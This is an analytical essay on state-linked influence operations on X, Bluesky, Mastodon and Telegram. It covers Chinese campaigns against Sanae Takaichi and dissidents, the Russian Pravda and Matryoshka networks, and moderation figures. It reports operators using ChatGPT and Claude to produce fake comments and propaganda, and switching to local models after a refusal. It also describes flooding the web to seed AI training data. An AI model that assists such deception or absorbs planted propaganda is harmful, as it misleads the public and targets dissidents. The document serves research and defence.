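Two Six Technologies is a US government contractor and offers a fuller version of the analysis on request, so it may benefit if foreign operators look skilled. But it also reports that most of these accounts get almost no response, which makes the threat look smaller. Its software identified covert accounts with 86% precision and 83% recall, so about one in seven of the accounts it flagged was a false alarm, and it missed about one in six covert accounts. The company didn't establish that either government ran the accounts, and it infers the use of AI mostly from changes in the posts.

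Two Six's definition matters more than these error rates. The company counted only accounts that persist and at least sometimes post openly pro-Russian or pro-Chinese material. It left out the disposable, single-story accounts that an operator would use for volume. *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) describes a bot farm of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts that X reported in August 2026. About 200 of them were posting in ways that could manipulate the American debate over AI and energy. X's count and Two Six's could both be right, because most of the 200,000 accounts may never have posted anything that Two Six's definition covers.

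Sadek and Fulde-Hardy studied a set of exposed campaigns, including CopyCop and Spamouflage, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that AI had increased the campaigns' speed and scale but that quality stayed low, with poor grammar, stiff artificial presenters and watermarks left on profile pictures. Their evidence is biased in the other direction, because careless campaigns are easier to catch. It also ends in 2025, and newer models make fewer such mistakes.

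Part of the disagreement may come from where each campaign posts. A website owner can publish thousands of articles without anyone objecting, as DC Weekly and the French agency did, but an account that posts constantly on X attracts attention, which can shorten its life in the formula. Suppose the AI account on the large platform doubles its output to four posts a day and the platform removes it after 15 days instead of 30. Its readers are then worth $300 instead of $600, a loss far greater than the cost of the posts. On a small platform that doesn't monitor posting volume, doubling the output would cost an extra $3 over 300 days. Two Six studied only X, so its figures can't show whether the same operators also post less on Gab or Telegram.

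## Posting one campaign on hundreds of sites

Two Six's counts don't extend beyond X. For a campaign that posts on hundreds of sites, the fullest figures come from the operators, because one of them asked ChatGPT to polish the team's status reports. OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement, banned the account and published its findings in February 2026. The user called the work "cyber special operations", which included covert posting, false reports against dissidents' accounts and pressure on their families. CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* notes that OpenAI has evidence of only one such account, so this information about the programme comes from one person's documents.

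### A plan and a refusal

In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help design a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a Chinese region. The draft had six parts. Operators would post hostile comments about Takaichi and amplify them. They would write to Japanese politicians, posing as foreign residents, to complain about her attitude to immigrants. They would use fake accounts and recruit real Japanese users to complain about the cost of living. They would also accuse her of far-right leanings, stir up anger about US tariffs to draw attention away from China, and praise conditions in Inner Mongolia.

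ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of October, the user returned with a status report on the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. The report covered the first five parts but left out Inner Mongolia, the subject that had provoked the campaign. According to the report, the operators had also asked Japanese influencers for support.

OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without its models, and the posts it found don't appear to come from them. The operators probably ran Chinese models on their own computers, according to OpenAI's account in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). The user wrote in one monthly report that teams in the province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both open-weight models, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. The refusal delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most. OpenAI wouldn't have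 known that the campaign had gone ahead if the user hadn't kept using ChatGPT for the paperwork.

Other Chinese teams also use American models to write posts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes staff at a private Chinese technology company, probably working for provincial governments, who used ChatGPT to write comments in the voices of ordinary Americans and to edit their own work reports. OpenAI doesn't know why they preferred ChatGPT to a Chinese model.

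### The posts against Takaichi

The status report listed the campaign's hashtags, including one that means "right-wing symbiont". That phrase was rare enough that OpenAI's investigators found the posts by searching for it.

| Platform | What OpenAI found | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| X | Memes, and English posts attacking Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan | Typically no reactions |
| Pixiv | Cartoons, some from an account that posted only on 27 October 2025 | At most 108 views |
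| Blogspot | Memes from an account registered that month | No figure |
| YouTube | One video, uploaded three times to a channel created on 27 October | At most four views |

The YouTube video's four views may all have come from the operators and OpenAI's investigators checking it, in which case no ordinary user saw it. The second upload used the original hashtag, and the third used a more idiomatic Japanese version that other accounts also began to use in November. Someone had evidently noticed the clumsy wording and corrected it. Other mistakes remained, including a meme on Blogspot with a Japanese caption but a Chinese title, from which Japanese readers could tell that a foreigner had probably posted it.

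The user said that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, so OpenAI found only the posts that were left. The removed posts probably did no better, because an account that lasts three days has little time to find readers, but only the platforms could check this.

Chinese officials also attacked Takaichi openly. After she suggested in November that Japan might respond with force if China attacked Taiwan, the Chinese embassy in Australia posted four videos on X criticising her and Japan, according to The Strategist's *Normalising disinformation*. The videos went up on 19 November, the same day that one covert X account posted five tweets with the original hashtag. Covert accounts could add the impression that ordinary people agreed with the embassy, but only if people saw their posts.

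A later set of accounts did little better. FDD's *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026) describes more than 330 fake accounts on X, Tumblr, Blogspot, Quora and YouTube between December 2025 and February 2026. One group called Takaichi corrupt and militaristic before Japan's election on 8 February, which she won by a landslide. FDD, a Washington think tank that wants the US government to create a permanent unit against such operations, considers the network very likely Chinese. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the analysis "groundless", BusinessWorld reported, while Takaichi's office said suspicious foreign accounts that post about Japanese elections threaten national security.

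### Fifty thousand posts

The wider programme had 300 operators in the user's province working on Chinese and foreign platforms, according to one of the user's reports. Other reports mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces. The user put the number of foreign platforms at more than 300. In one update, the user recorded that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts had drawn more than 300 shares or comments.

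By that measure, the success rate is below 150 / 50,000, or 0.3%. The unit had fewer successful posts than platforms, so at least 50 platforms had no successful posts.

Some of the 150 may have had no real readers either, because operators can do the sharing themselves. DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) describes a Facebook post that fake profiles shared more than 300 times, with no sign of a genuine reader. That post would have counted as a success in the user's update. FDD found four X accounts with almost no followers whose posts drew thousands of replies and reposts from other fake accounts, apparently to get X's algorithm to recommend the posts to real users.

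But 300 shares is a high bar. A post on a small forum could have several hundred real readers and get far fewer shares than that. A count of posts that drew no reaction would be more useful. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* gives one for six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed in 2022. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) had no likes.

A team of 300 working at the speed of Cyber Front Z's commenters could write 50,000 posts in about one working day. The unit may have been smaller than 300, and the period the update covers is unknown. Still, Western platforms were probably a minor part of the job, since the user described millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands on foreign ones.

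Staff who write to their superiors have reasons to exaggerate. Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Adversarial Threat Report* about the contractors behind Doppelganger, who profit from a campaign as long as the client believes in it. Police officers don't depend on clients, but they may still want to look busy. It's also easy to reach 300 platforms if each forum and comment section counts as one. The unflattering figures are easier to believe, since few people would invent the loss of almost 200 accounts to impress a superior, though the user may have considered 150 popular posts a good result.

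OpenAI could check some claims from outside. The hashtag existed, and accounts that used it had creation dates clustered around late October. The user also described operators spreading a fake obituary and gravestone photos of Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive. Voice of America had reported such a campaign in 2023. OpenAI could not check the number of staff or the total number of posts.

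### Spamouflage and its small sites

According to the user, the teams had also built a website called "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published personal details of more than 20 dissidents. OpenAI had found a site with that name in 2024 and linked it to Spamouflage, the network that posted political essays on Gab and Wattpad. Other researchers call the network Dragonbridge, Taizi Flood or Empire Dragon (Fulde-Hardy, 2026, *Save the Date for Spamouflage*).

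Ben Nimmo and colleagues connected Spamouflage to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement in 2023, when Meta removed 7,704 of the network's Facebook accounts. Nimmo also co-wrote the 2019 Graphika study that named the network and now works as an investigator at OpenAI, so the three organisations' findings aren't fully independent. But the targets also overlap. The X account that posted five tweets against Takaichi on 19 November had been active only once before, in January 2025, when it posted nine replies to the dissident Li Ying, known as Teacher Li. Some of them insulted Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders.

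In 2019, Spamouflage typically posted on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. By 2023, Meta had found it on more than 50 platforms, including a Nigerian forum, an Indonesian one and a site for Chinese people in Melbourne. Attacks on a Chinese virologist appeared on the travel site TripAdvisor. Meta thinks its own removals pushed the operators towards smaller sites. This is fairly good evidence of displacement, although Meta has an interest in believing that its enforcement works. The operators also never left Facebook, where much of their later activity was sharing links to articles they had planted elsewhere.

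Small sites can supply the sources for such articles. The operators apparently wrote a 66-page "research paper" blaming the United States for COVID-19, which repeatedly misspelled the names of its main figures, and uploaded it to Zenodo, a repository for scientific work. They promoted it in two videos on YouTube and Vimeo. An article on LiveJournal, Tumblr and Medium then cited the paper and embedded the videos. Accounts on Facebook, X, Quora and Reddit shared links to the article, which led readers back to what looked like research.

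Most of the posting was cruder. An account would typically post the same article five to ten times over a few days, and accounts on other sites did the same, so one article could appear hundreds of times. So many copies are hard to remove, but Nimmo and colleagues suspect that this may have been accidental and that the operators were trying to meet a production quota. Some comments came with what looked like a serial number, as if someone had copied them from a numbered list. The accounts were busiest in mid-morning, early afternoon and evening, Beijing time, with breaks for lunch and supper. The user's habit of counting posts and platforms fits the quota explanation well. Staff judged by volume would have no reason to stop posting on a site that nobody reads.

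The copies also help investigators, who can search for a headline such as "Rummors and truth of COVID-19" and find the network on many sites at once, much as OpenAI did with the hashtag.

Follower counts are a poor guide to Spamouflage's audience. About 560,000 accounts followed the Facebook pages that Meta removed, but the operators had probably bought the pages from spammers, along with fake followers in Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil. One page had advertised lingerie in Chinese before it abruptly switched to posting in English about riots in Kazakhstan.

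AI has improved the images in these campaigns more than their reach. DFRLab compared Spamouflage's attacks on the Tibetan exile leader Penpa Tsering in 2022 and 2026 and found that the later ones had much better images but still drew almost no genuine reactions. Some operators now seem to be taking over audiences that other people built. Graphika's *The #Americans*, published days before the US midterm elections of November 2026, describes an X account about Philippine culture with more than 200,000 followers, which operators had bought, hijacked or otherwise acquired. The account was posting about American politics and other fake accounts were promoting it, but most of the reactions still came from inside the network.

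### Taking dissidents' names on Bluesky

Some fake accounts can be useful without followers. According to the user, operators opened Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents to pre-empt the dissidents' own use of the platform. Russian campaigns, by contrast, have used Bluesky to publish propaganda. OpenAI searched the site by hand and found five accounts that appeared to impersonate Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024. Smaller batches imitated Li Ying and Cai Xia, a former professor at the Chinese Communist Party's Central Party School. OpenAI couldn't establish who had made the accounts, but a prankster would be unlikely to open five in one person's name on the same day.

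The date makes sense because Bluesky was still expanding its moderation team after the post-election rush of new users. If Hui had moved there from X, readers would have had to work out which of six accounts was genuine. The user claimed that operators had also created dozens of Hui lookalikes on X. In November 2025, searching X for Hui's name put fakes at the top instead of the verified account, which had about 11,000 followers. On Bluesky, the fakes would have had no established account to compete with.

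Spamouflage has also impersonated its critics. Guilbert (2025) reported for Euronews that after the 2024 floods in Valencia, it posed as Safeguard Defenders on Facebook, TikTok and X and called for the overthrow of the Spanish government. In June and July 2026, Fulde-Hardy found it spreading altered flyers with false information about events held by Safeguard Defenders and by Tibetan and Uyghur groups. Such a flyer can keep a supporter away from a protest even if nobody likes or shares it.

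OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that anyone who judges these operations by likes and retweets is "missing the point", because they combine online manipulation with offline coercion. The user described operators who posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, and other targets who lost followers or stopped posting. However, the evidence for these successes comes from the same staff reports as the platform counts, and three of the named targets, including Li and Hui, still had active X accounts at the end of November 2025.

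The Bluesky accounts are harder to judge. They have no value under the formula for an account's return, which counts only readers. But they cost almost nothing to open, and they would have succeeded if a dissident looked for an available username, found five copies of their own account and decided to stay on X.

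## Propaganda accounts on Bluesky and the fediverse

Users can report the five fake Hui Bo accounts on Bluesky to one company. If the operators had opened them on five different fediverse servers, users would have had to complain to five volunteers, each free to ignore the complaint. Russian operators have posted on both networks, and their accounts generally last longer on the fediverse.

### Where each network can stop an account

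A fediverse account belongs to one server, which sends copies of the account's posts to other servers where it has followers. The home server's administrator can delete the account. Otherwise, the administrator of each other server has to protect their own users by blocking the account or acting against its whole server. They can "limit" the server, which hides its posts from people who don't follow the accounts that wrote them, or "suspend" it, which cuts off all contact.

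Bluesky accounts also have a host, called a personal data server. Outsiders run most of the thousands of these servers, but Bluesky is the largest host, and its app also shows posts from the others. Bluesky can close accounts on its own servers, and it can hide accounts on other servers from its app without asking the host. It also attaches labels, such as "spam" or "adult", and users choose whether to see the labelled posts. Outside groups can publish labels too, but these affect only their subscribers.

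| Step | Fediverse | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a sign-up | Administrator of the chosen server | Bluesky or the independent host |
| Deleting the account | The same administrator | Bluesky or the independent host |
| Hiding its posts from everyone else | Every other administrator, separately | Bluesky, for all users of its app |
| Warning others | Shared lists of bad servers, which administrators may adopt | Labels, which users may subscribe to |

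An influence campaign has to get past a single moderation team on Bluesky, but on the fediverse it only has to find a few inattentive server administrators.

A small service called Bridgy connects the two networks. When a Mastodon user follows Bridgy's account, the service copies that user's posts to Bluesky, under a username ending in "ap.brid.gy". Bluesky can remove the copy but not the original.

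### The Pravda network reaches Mastodon

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin material. *Roska Bridge* (Zoé D., 2026), a study for the Finnish company CheckFirst, reports that the network covers more than 90 countries. The French agency VIGINUM, which investigates foreign influence campaigns, calls the network Portal Kombat. The EU has sanctioned TigerWeb, the company that runs the network, and its owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko.

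On 5 October 2025, the non-profit IFTAS published *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services*, a public alert to fediverse administrators about accounts spreading similar material. IFTAS had been tracking the accounts on Mastodon servers since 15 September. Antibot4Navalny, a group of volunteers who track Russian bots, had noticed the same accounts arriving on Bluesky through the bridge. CheckFirst found them separately while following a hashtag about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before that country's election.

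The bridge between Mastodon and Bluesky helped expose the campaign. The accounts were scattered over many Mastodon servers, so no administrator could see more than a few, but their copies appeared side by side on Bluesky, with identical usernames, subjects and posting times.

Most accounts had odd biographies that a program had apparently assembled from a job, a hobby and a city. One read "Archaeologist who cares about the welfare of amphibians and keeps up with Cooking", beside a photo that seems to show a real psychotherapist in Colorado. Others posed as BBC News, Euronews or the Russian exile outlet Meduza. New accounts usually did nothing for a week or so, then followed the bridge and started posting, often in the server's main language, with links to pro-Russian Telegram channels and sentences that broke off midway.

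IFTAS had counted over 300 accounts by 14 October, 571 by 25 October, more than 1,400 by mid-January 2026 and 2,500 by 17 April. The count grew by about 12 accounts a day between January and April. The known accounts were spread over 180 servers by late May, so an average server would have gained one about every two weeks, too slowly for most volunteers to see a pattern.

Some of the growth in suspected accounts may come from better searching, but few of the accounts seem to be mistakes. According to IFTAS's *Suspected Portal Kombat Accounts*, 14 of 2,140 had turned out to be false positives by April 2026. IFTAS asks administrators to report misidentified accounts, so it may not hear of every error.

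### How firm the link to Pravda is

In October 2025, IFTAS wrote that the accounts might belong to the Pravda network. Antibot4Navalny linked them to the network in April 2026, and Zoé D. considered the link probable in July, though "without formal proof". By December, IFTAS named Portal Kombat as the operator without qualification.

The main evidence is that accounts on Bluesky copied the text, pictures, emojis and links of Pravda articles, apparently within minutes. According to the study, one Serbian article went up at 7:38 GMT on 23 April 2026 and its copy at 7:45 GMT. But the Internet Archive had already saved the copy at 5:47 GMT, so at least one of these times is in another time zone. The seven-minute gap is right only if the times for the article and its copy are in the same time zone.

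The copying strongly suggests an automatic feed, but anybody can build a program that copies a public website. The study's sample may include such programs, since the accounts "searchengine" and "finland", both on the server activitypub.awakari.com, look more like automatic news feeds than invented people. The throwaway email addresses, invented biographies and coordinated batches of new accounts are harder to explain innocently. They show that someone was running a deceptive operation to spread Pravda's material, though it could be a contractor or an admirer rather than TigerWeb itself.

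The accounts had hardly any readers. Two of them had no followers after two weeks, although they posted up to 200 times a day. IFTAS believes the operators want to fill the web with so many copies that AI language models absorb them. This would explain why the operators continue without an audience, and why the accounts follow each other. If one account has a follower on each of the other 179 servers, a single post produces 180 copies. But the operators also seem to want human readers, since the accounts use popular hashtags such as #Hormuz, and some promote Max, a Russian state-backed messenger that requires a Russian phone number.

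### Getting the accounts removed

IFTAS reported the accounts to the administrators of the servers that hosted them. IFTAS (2026) wrote in February that some administrators had deleted the accounts, some had asked why they should trust its findings, and others had "no intention" of removing anything. Zoé D. contacted ten administrators, and two replied.

One of the two said that requiring manual approval for new members had greatly reduced the problem, but the study still found about ten inactive fake accounts on that server. The other explained that operators got around approval by getting an administrator to accept one convincing account, then using its invitations to bring in more.

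By the end of May 2026, administrators had suspended roughly 60% of the known accounts, according to IFTAS (2026). Most of the other 1,000 or so were on abandoned or unmanaged servers. IFTAS keeps a list of such servers, which other administrators can import to limit or suspend them all at once.

IFTAS takes at least 22 days to add a server to the list. It reports the spam accounts, writes to the server's administrator on the network after seven days, emails them after seven more, and starts a review after another seven. An account that posts 200 times a day could publish 4,400 posts in that time. The delay gives administrators who are ill or on holiday time to respond, because suspending a server also cuts off its innocent users. When a reader asked how a decentralised system would react to such attacks, IFTAS replied "Not very well" and estimated that 5% of servers had blocked the known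 sources.

In early May 2026, at least twelve accounts posted the same sentence blaming "Ukrainian #Nazis" for the fire that killed dozens of people in Odessa in 2014. The accounts that the study traced were all on one server, so its administrator could have stopped them in a few minutes after noticing the repetition, even without recognising the propaganda.

Bluesky appears to have handled these accounts better than Mastodon. In a sample of 24 accounts bridged from Mastodon, none was active on Bluesky for more than a few weeks, while many of the originals kept posting after the copies stopped. Bluesky didn't answer CheckFirst's questions, so CheckFirst assumed that Bluesky's moderators had removed the copies. That is a reasonable assumption, because Bridgy's staff told CheckFirst that Bluesky actively looks for these accounts. Bridgy has two part-time staff, who say they have no deep expertise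 in misinformation.

### From the bridge to independent hosts

According to IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026), published on 5 December, the operators switched in November 2026 to registering accounts directly on independent AT Protocol hosts that accept anyone. They open only a handful a day on each, too few to set off automatic limits on sign-ups. IFTAS advises hosts to require invitation codes, add a test that blocks automated sign-ups, check for throwaway email addresses, or close registration if nobody is monitoring it.

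After the move, the accounts no longer use Bridgy or carry the "ap.brid.gy" ending that CheckFirst used to find them. Bluesky can still hide them from its app, so a negligent host does less damage to human readers than a negligent Mastodon server. But the posts remain on the host, where any program that collects data from the network can download them. If IFTAS is right that language models are the target, hiding the accounts in the app may not hurt the operators much.

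### Matryoshka and its borrowed identities

The Pravda accounts hardly tried to look like trustworthy people. Another Russian operation, which researchers call Matryoshka, Operation Overload or Storm-1679, used the names of real experts. It specialises in fake news reports that carry the logos of outlets such as Reuters and France 24. Its operators also seem to want fact-checkers to debunk the reports, because debunking spreads the claims.

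Researchers first reported Matryoshka on Bluesky in December 2024. FDD's *Russian Malign Influence Campaigns Expand Onto Bluesky* (2025) describes posts in which AI imitated the voices of professors at leading institutions to attack Ukraine. Accounts from Doppelganger and Portal Kombat, and several linked to RT, appeared on Bluesky around the same time. FDD thought Moscow wanted to reach the liberal users who had left X, much as it had used alternative platforms to reach the right. Bluesky then had 20 full-time employees, plus contract moderators.

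A Clemson University team followed the campaign through January and February 2025, when it supported the German right ahead of the federal election. In *Operation Overload*, Fecher, Warren and colleagues (2026) found that the operators had stolen the identities of moderately well-known people, from political candidates to university staff. Many had accounts on X but hadn't yet joined Bluesky, so users there had no real account to compare with the fake. The operators who impersonated Hui Bo exploited the same absence from Bluesky.

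Bluesky's moderators seem to have caught much of this. heise online's *Russian disinformation campaigns discover Bluesky* reported that most of the Matryoshka posts found by the news agency AFP had apparently disappeared, and suggested that the operators might be testing the platform's defences. In 2025 Bluesky also began verifying accounts and let organisations such as news outlets and universities verify their own staff. By the end of the year, only 4,327 of its 41 million accounts had a verification badge, so most professors were still easy to impersonate.

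### Hijacking real accounts

Verification doesn't help if an operator hijacks the real account, as happened in spring 2026. The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026), a New York Times article, describes waves of hijackings from April until at least mid-May. Ben Gilbert, an economist at the Colorado School of Mines who rarely posts, learned from a reporter that his account had shared a video blaming police shortages in France on French support for Ukraine. A filmmaker's account posted a video altered with AI to make a Canadian police official appear to criticise Emmanuel Macron.

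Clemson's researchers attributed the hijackings to Matryoshka and linked them to the Social Design Agency, the Moscow company that helped run Doppelganger. Neither the Times nor AFP explained how the researchers made the connection. The United States, the EU and Britain have sanctioned the company for its information campaigns. It didn't respond to the Times.

Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (2026) reports that Darren Linvill of Clemson told AFP he had tracked a couple of hundred hacked accounts and that the real number was probably far higher. He thought the victims looked targeted. Bluesky said most of the accounts were old and dormant and that the attackers had probably used passwords leaked from other services. The company benefits from this explanation, since it means nobody broke into its own systems, but it is plausible. Many journalists and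 academics have Bluesky accounts, so an attacker who tried leaked passwords at random would also have hit a good number of them.

Hijacked accounts are harder to moderate than fake ones. They have a real history and real followers, so moderators can't identify them by recent creation dates or nonsensical biographies. Removing them also punishes their owners. Pamela Wood, a political reporter at The Baltimore Banner, was on holiday on 28 April when Bluesky suspended her account over a video she hadn't posted.

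The campaign reached few people. Bluesky removed up to a couple of thousand posts, which averaged 50 views each, or about 100,000 in total. Millions of people saw an earlier Matryoshka campaign that falsely claimed the US aid agency USAID had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Russian influence operation hijacks Bluesky accounts to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda*, the institute's Joseph Bodnar calls the operation a "perception hack", meaning that it gains more from its reputation than from persuading anyone. News coverage of the hijackings very likely reached more people than the posts did.

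Matryoshka still operates on X as well as Bluesky. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) reports that Antibot4Navalny identified 16 videos with the CNN logo in which supposed celebrities urged Americans not to vote for Democrats. At least eight posts with such videos appeared on X on 11 and 12 September.

### What Bluesky's removals show

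Bluesky linked most of the 3,619 accounts it removed in 2025 to foreign state-aligned actors, including some "likely operating from Russia", and smaller numbers to other suspected state campaigns. It published no breakdown by country and no list of accounts, so outsiders can't check the attribution. The company says it relied more on technical traces and behaviour, such as signs of coordination, than on what the accounts posted.

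The total could reflect strong enforcement or heavy targeting, because it depends on both:

accounts removed = accounts opened × share caught.

If the roughly 3,600 influence-operation accounts that Bluesky removed were 90% of the total, operators opened about 4,000. If they were 10%, operators opened about 36,000. The removal count is also a minimum, since Bluesky closed 2.08 million accounts that year, mostly for spam and other deception, and some of these may have belonged to unidentified influence operations. Strict enforcement can also raise the count, because an operator who can open accounts easily will replace each one that disappears, and Bluesky will then remove the replacement.

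Outside evidence supports both explanations. At least three Russian operations were active on Bluesky in early 2025, and the Mastodon accounts began to arrive over the bridge that September, so the platform was certainly a target. The bridged accounts disappeared from Bluesky but survived on Mastodon. Because the same operators ran the same accounts in both places, this difference is the best available evidence of enforcement.

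Bluesky removed 4,907 accounts for state-backed activity in 2026 up to 29 May, or about 33 a day, compared with ten a day in 2025. That is more than three times the 2025 rate, but Arab News reports that Bluesky described it as roughly double. The company may have compared it with the end of 2025, when it was removing more accounts, or counted differently. It is unclear whether the total includes hijacked accounts that Bluesky later returned to their owners.

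IFTAS's list could help separate targeting from enforcement because it includes Mastodon accounts whether or not Bluesky has removed their copies. Researchers could check what share of the bridged accounts on the list Bluesky removed, and how many days each lasted. This would measure enforcement against one fairly crude campaign, but Bluesky would probably do worse against well-made personas.

### Openness helps both sides

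Anyone can set up a server on an open network, and some people later lose interest and leave theirs running with registration open. Roth and Lai interviewed developers, administrators and moderators of federated platforms and found that these groups had particular trouble dealing with coordinated behaviour and spam.

Shared blocklists are the fediverse's main substitute for a central moderator. *Fediverse Blocklists* identifies three problems with them: a list doesn't explain why a server is on it, a server is either on it or not, and lists tend to grow. IFTAS has dealt with some of this by publishing its criteria, distinguishing between limiting and suspending a server, and hearing appeals. But it also says it is highly unlikely ever to take a server off its list, which is a lot of power for an organisation with one unpaid full-time worker.

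The same openness lets outsiders investigate. All posts on Bluesky are public, so CheckFirst could collect data on thousands of accounts without asking the company. Large platforms have become harder to study. In autumn 2026, people claimed that Ukrainian strikes on the Russian technology company Yandex had silenced Russian bots. DiResta (2026) found in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that the evidence didn't establish this and that shrinking access to data made such claims harder to check.

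Public data doesn't include the log-in records and internet addresses that can tie accounts to one operator. CheckFirst also couldn't access some private Mastodon servers and never established how large the network there was. Operators can read whatever investigators publish about them, and the Pravda accounts changed their methods often. IFTAS therefore shares some of its indicators only with administrators who ask.

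## Telegram as a source, a relay and a comment section

Telegram's public channels are almost as open to investigators as Bluesky. Anyone can read them in a web browser without an account, and search engines index them. Telegram reports over a billion active users, but individual channels can be small. A channel for a single Moldovan district may have a few hundred subscribers and one administrator, who has to deal with unwanted comments much as a volunteer on a Mastodon server does.

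### How posts travel

Only a channel's administrators can post in it. Posts appear under the channel's name, and Telegram doesn't show subscribers which accounts manage the channel. An operator can therefore publish under a channel name and picture without inventing a persona. Owners can schedule posts or use bots to publish automatically. A post's view counter includes views of forwarded copies, so a high count doesn't mean the channel itself has many readers.

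Channel owners can also allow comments by linking the channel to a discussion group. Comments then appear both under the post and in the group, where administrators can moderate them. People who own a public channel can comment under its name instead of their own, including on other people's channels.

### What Telegram removes

Telegram blocked 43.5 million groups and channels in 2025, according to *Durov deems GTA 6 less realistic as crime gangs don't use Telegram* (Ancell, 2026). By early September 2026, it had blocked another 24,954,440, or roughly 100,000 a day. Telegram attributed 394,655 of these to child sexual abuse material and 173,437 to terrorism, together 2.3% of the 2026 total. It doesn't break down the rest or give a figure for influence operations. Much of the remainder is probably spam, fraud and illegal trade.

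Telegram's moderators rely on user reports, machine learning and, since early 2024, newer AI tools. They act on complaints about illegal public content but not about private groups. The company promises not to block anyone who "peacefully expresses alternative opinions", and says it won't help governments that outlaw criticism. These commitments protect dissidents, but taken literally they also protect a paid commenter who poses as a grateful resident of an occupied town.

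The totals also leave out the user accounts that write comments. Telegram deletes some of these, but channel administrators handle day-to-day comment moderation by hand (Kireev, Mykhno and colleagues, 2024, *Characterizing and Detecting Propaganda-Spreading Accounts on Telegram*). Administrators told the researchers that removing propaganda takes a lot of effort, according to EPFL's *First propaganda detection mechanism for Telegram*.

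### One writer behind many accounts

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. At least some of the users were probably in Russia. The users produced text in Russian, English and Spanish, and some of it appeared under the Rybar name.

The main user also generated batches of short English comments. OpenAI's investigators searched for the exact wording and found many of the comments on Telegram and X accounts that declared no connection to Rybar and seemed to come from different parts of the world. Four Telegram accounts posted comments from one batch. The second quoted the first and the fourth quoted the third, so the accounts looked like strangers replying to each other.

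OpenAI couldn't establish how the text got from the ChatGPT user to these accounts. The user may have run the accounts or supplied text to the people who did. The accounts also posted material that didn't come from ChatGPT, which is consistent with either explanation.

The same channels posted links to REST Media, an outlet that researchers had already connected to Rybar. In August 2025, the user gave ChatGPT a REST article accusing Germany of building an influence network in Moldova and asked it for comments about the article. Three Telegram channels each posted one of the comments with a link to the article. A reader who followed all three would have seen three apparently independent recommendations.

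Rybar may also have wanted to sell such services. The user had ChatGPT translate a list of services the network could offer unnamed clients, including Telegram and X accounts, a website of "investigative journalism" about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. Another prompt concerned a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, with local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project would have cost up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched these plans, so they may have remained proposals.

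OpenAI put the operation at the top end of Category Three because its posts had spread widely across social media, though no mainstream outlet had repeated them. Many of the accounts already had tens of thousands of followers, and views on X depended mostly on follower count.

### From Telegram post to news article

Telegram can also supply the source material for AI-generated articles. In September 2026, Anthropic described a contractor with links to Russia who copied posts from Telegram channels and had Claude turn them into articles in Latin American Spanish. The articles were for Sputnik en Español, the Russian state outlet's Spanish service, and a Sputnik presenter and producer supervised the work. The contractor also supplied material to @ATodaPotencia, a supposedly independent Telegram channel that makes Kremlin narratives look like local commentary.

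A claim could therefore start in one Telegram channel and return to Telegram in Spanish, under a name that readers wouldn't associate with Russia. A forwarded post normally shows which channel it came from. Rewriting the post removes that name, along with the matching text that investigators search for. Sputnik publishes openly as state media, but the Spanish-language channel conceals its source.

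A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Moldovan and Romanian news, opinion polls and the opposition's social media posts into Russian-language propaganda articles. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, and a network of other outlets repeated them, so anyone who checked a story would have found several sources that seemed to confirm it. The same person spread false claims about President Maia Sandu before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025.

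Anthropic could match only one Telegram post exactly to Claude's output, and that post had about 2,000 views. Anthropic doesn't know what share of the outlets' work went through Claude. The outlets already had editors and audiences, so Claude probably helped mainly by letting each employee produce more. In the Central African Republic, the operator behind the radio campaign exported posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels to analyse and copy their style.

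### Thirty-nine local channels in Moldova

Operators can also build their own network of channels to pass on posts. Victoria Olari describes one in *Telegram network seeks to manipulate Moldova's local political discourse* (2025), published by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Its 39 channels, created in May 2024, were named after Moldovan regions and had AI-generated profile pictures. They promoted Ilan Shor, a pro-Russian Moldovan politician, and attacked Sandu's government and the country's plans to join the EU.

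Much of what the channels posted was harmless. They greeted readers every morning and evening, often with pictures of animals or landscapes, and carried local news. In between, they posted about politics, and 19,327 of 41,967 text messages (46%) dealt with geopolitics.

The network was identifiable from its forwarding figures. One channel, named after the Arch of Triumph in Chișinău, was the main source, and its messages typically had exactly 38 forwards, one for each of the other channels. Nearly 12,000 of the 56,276 messages DFRLab collected were synchronised to the second.

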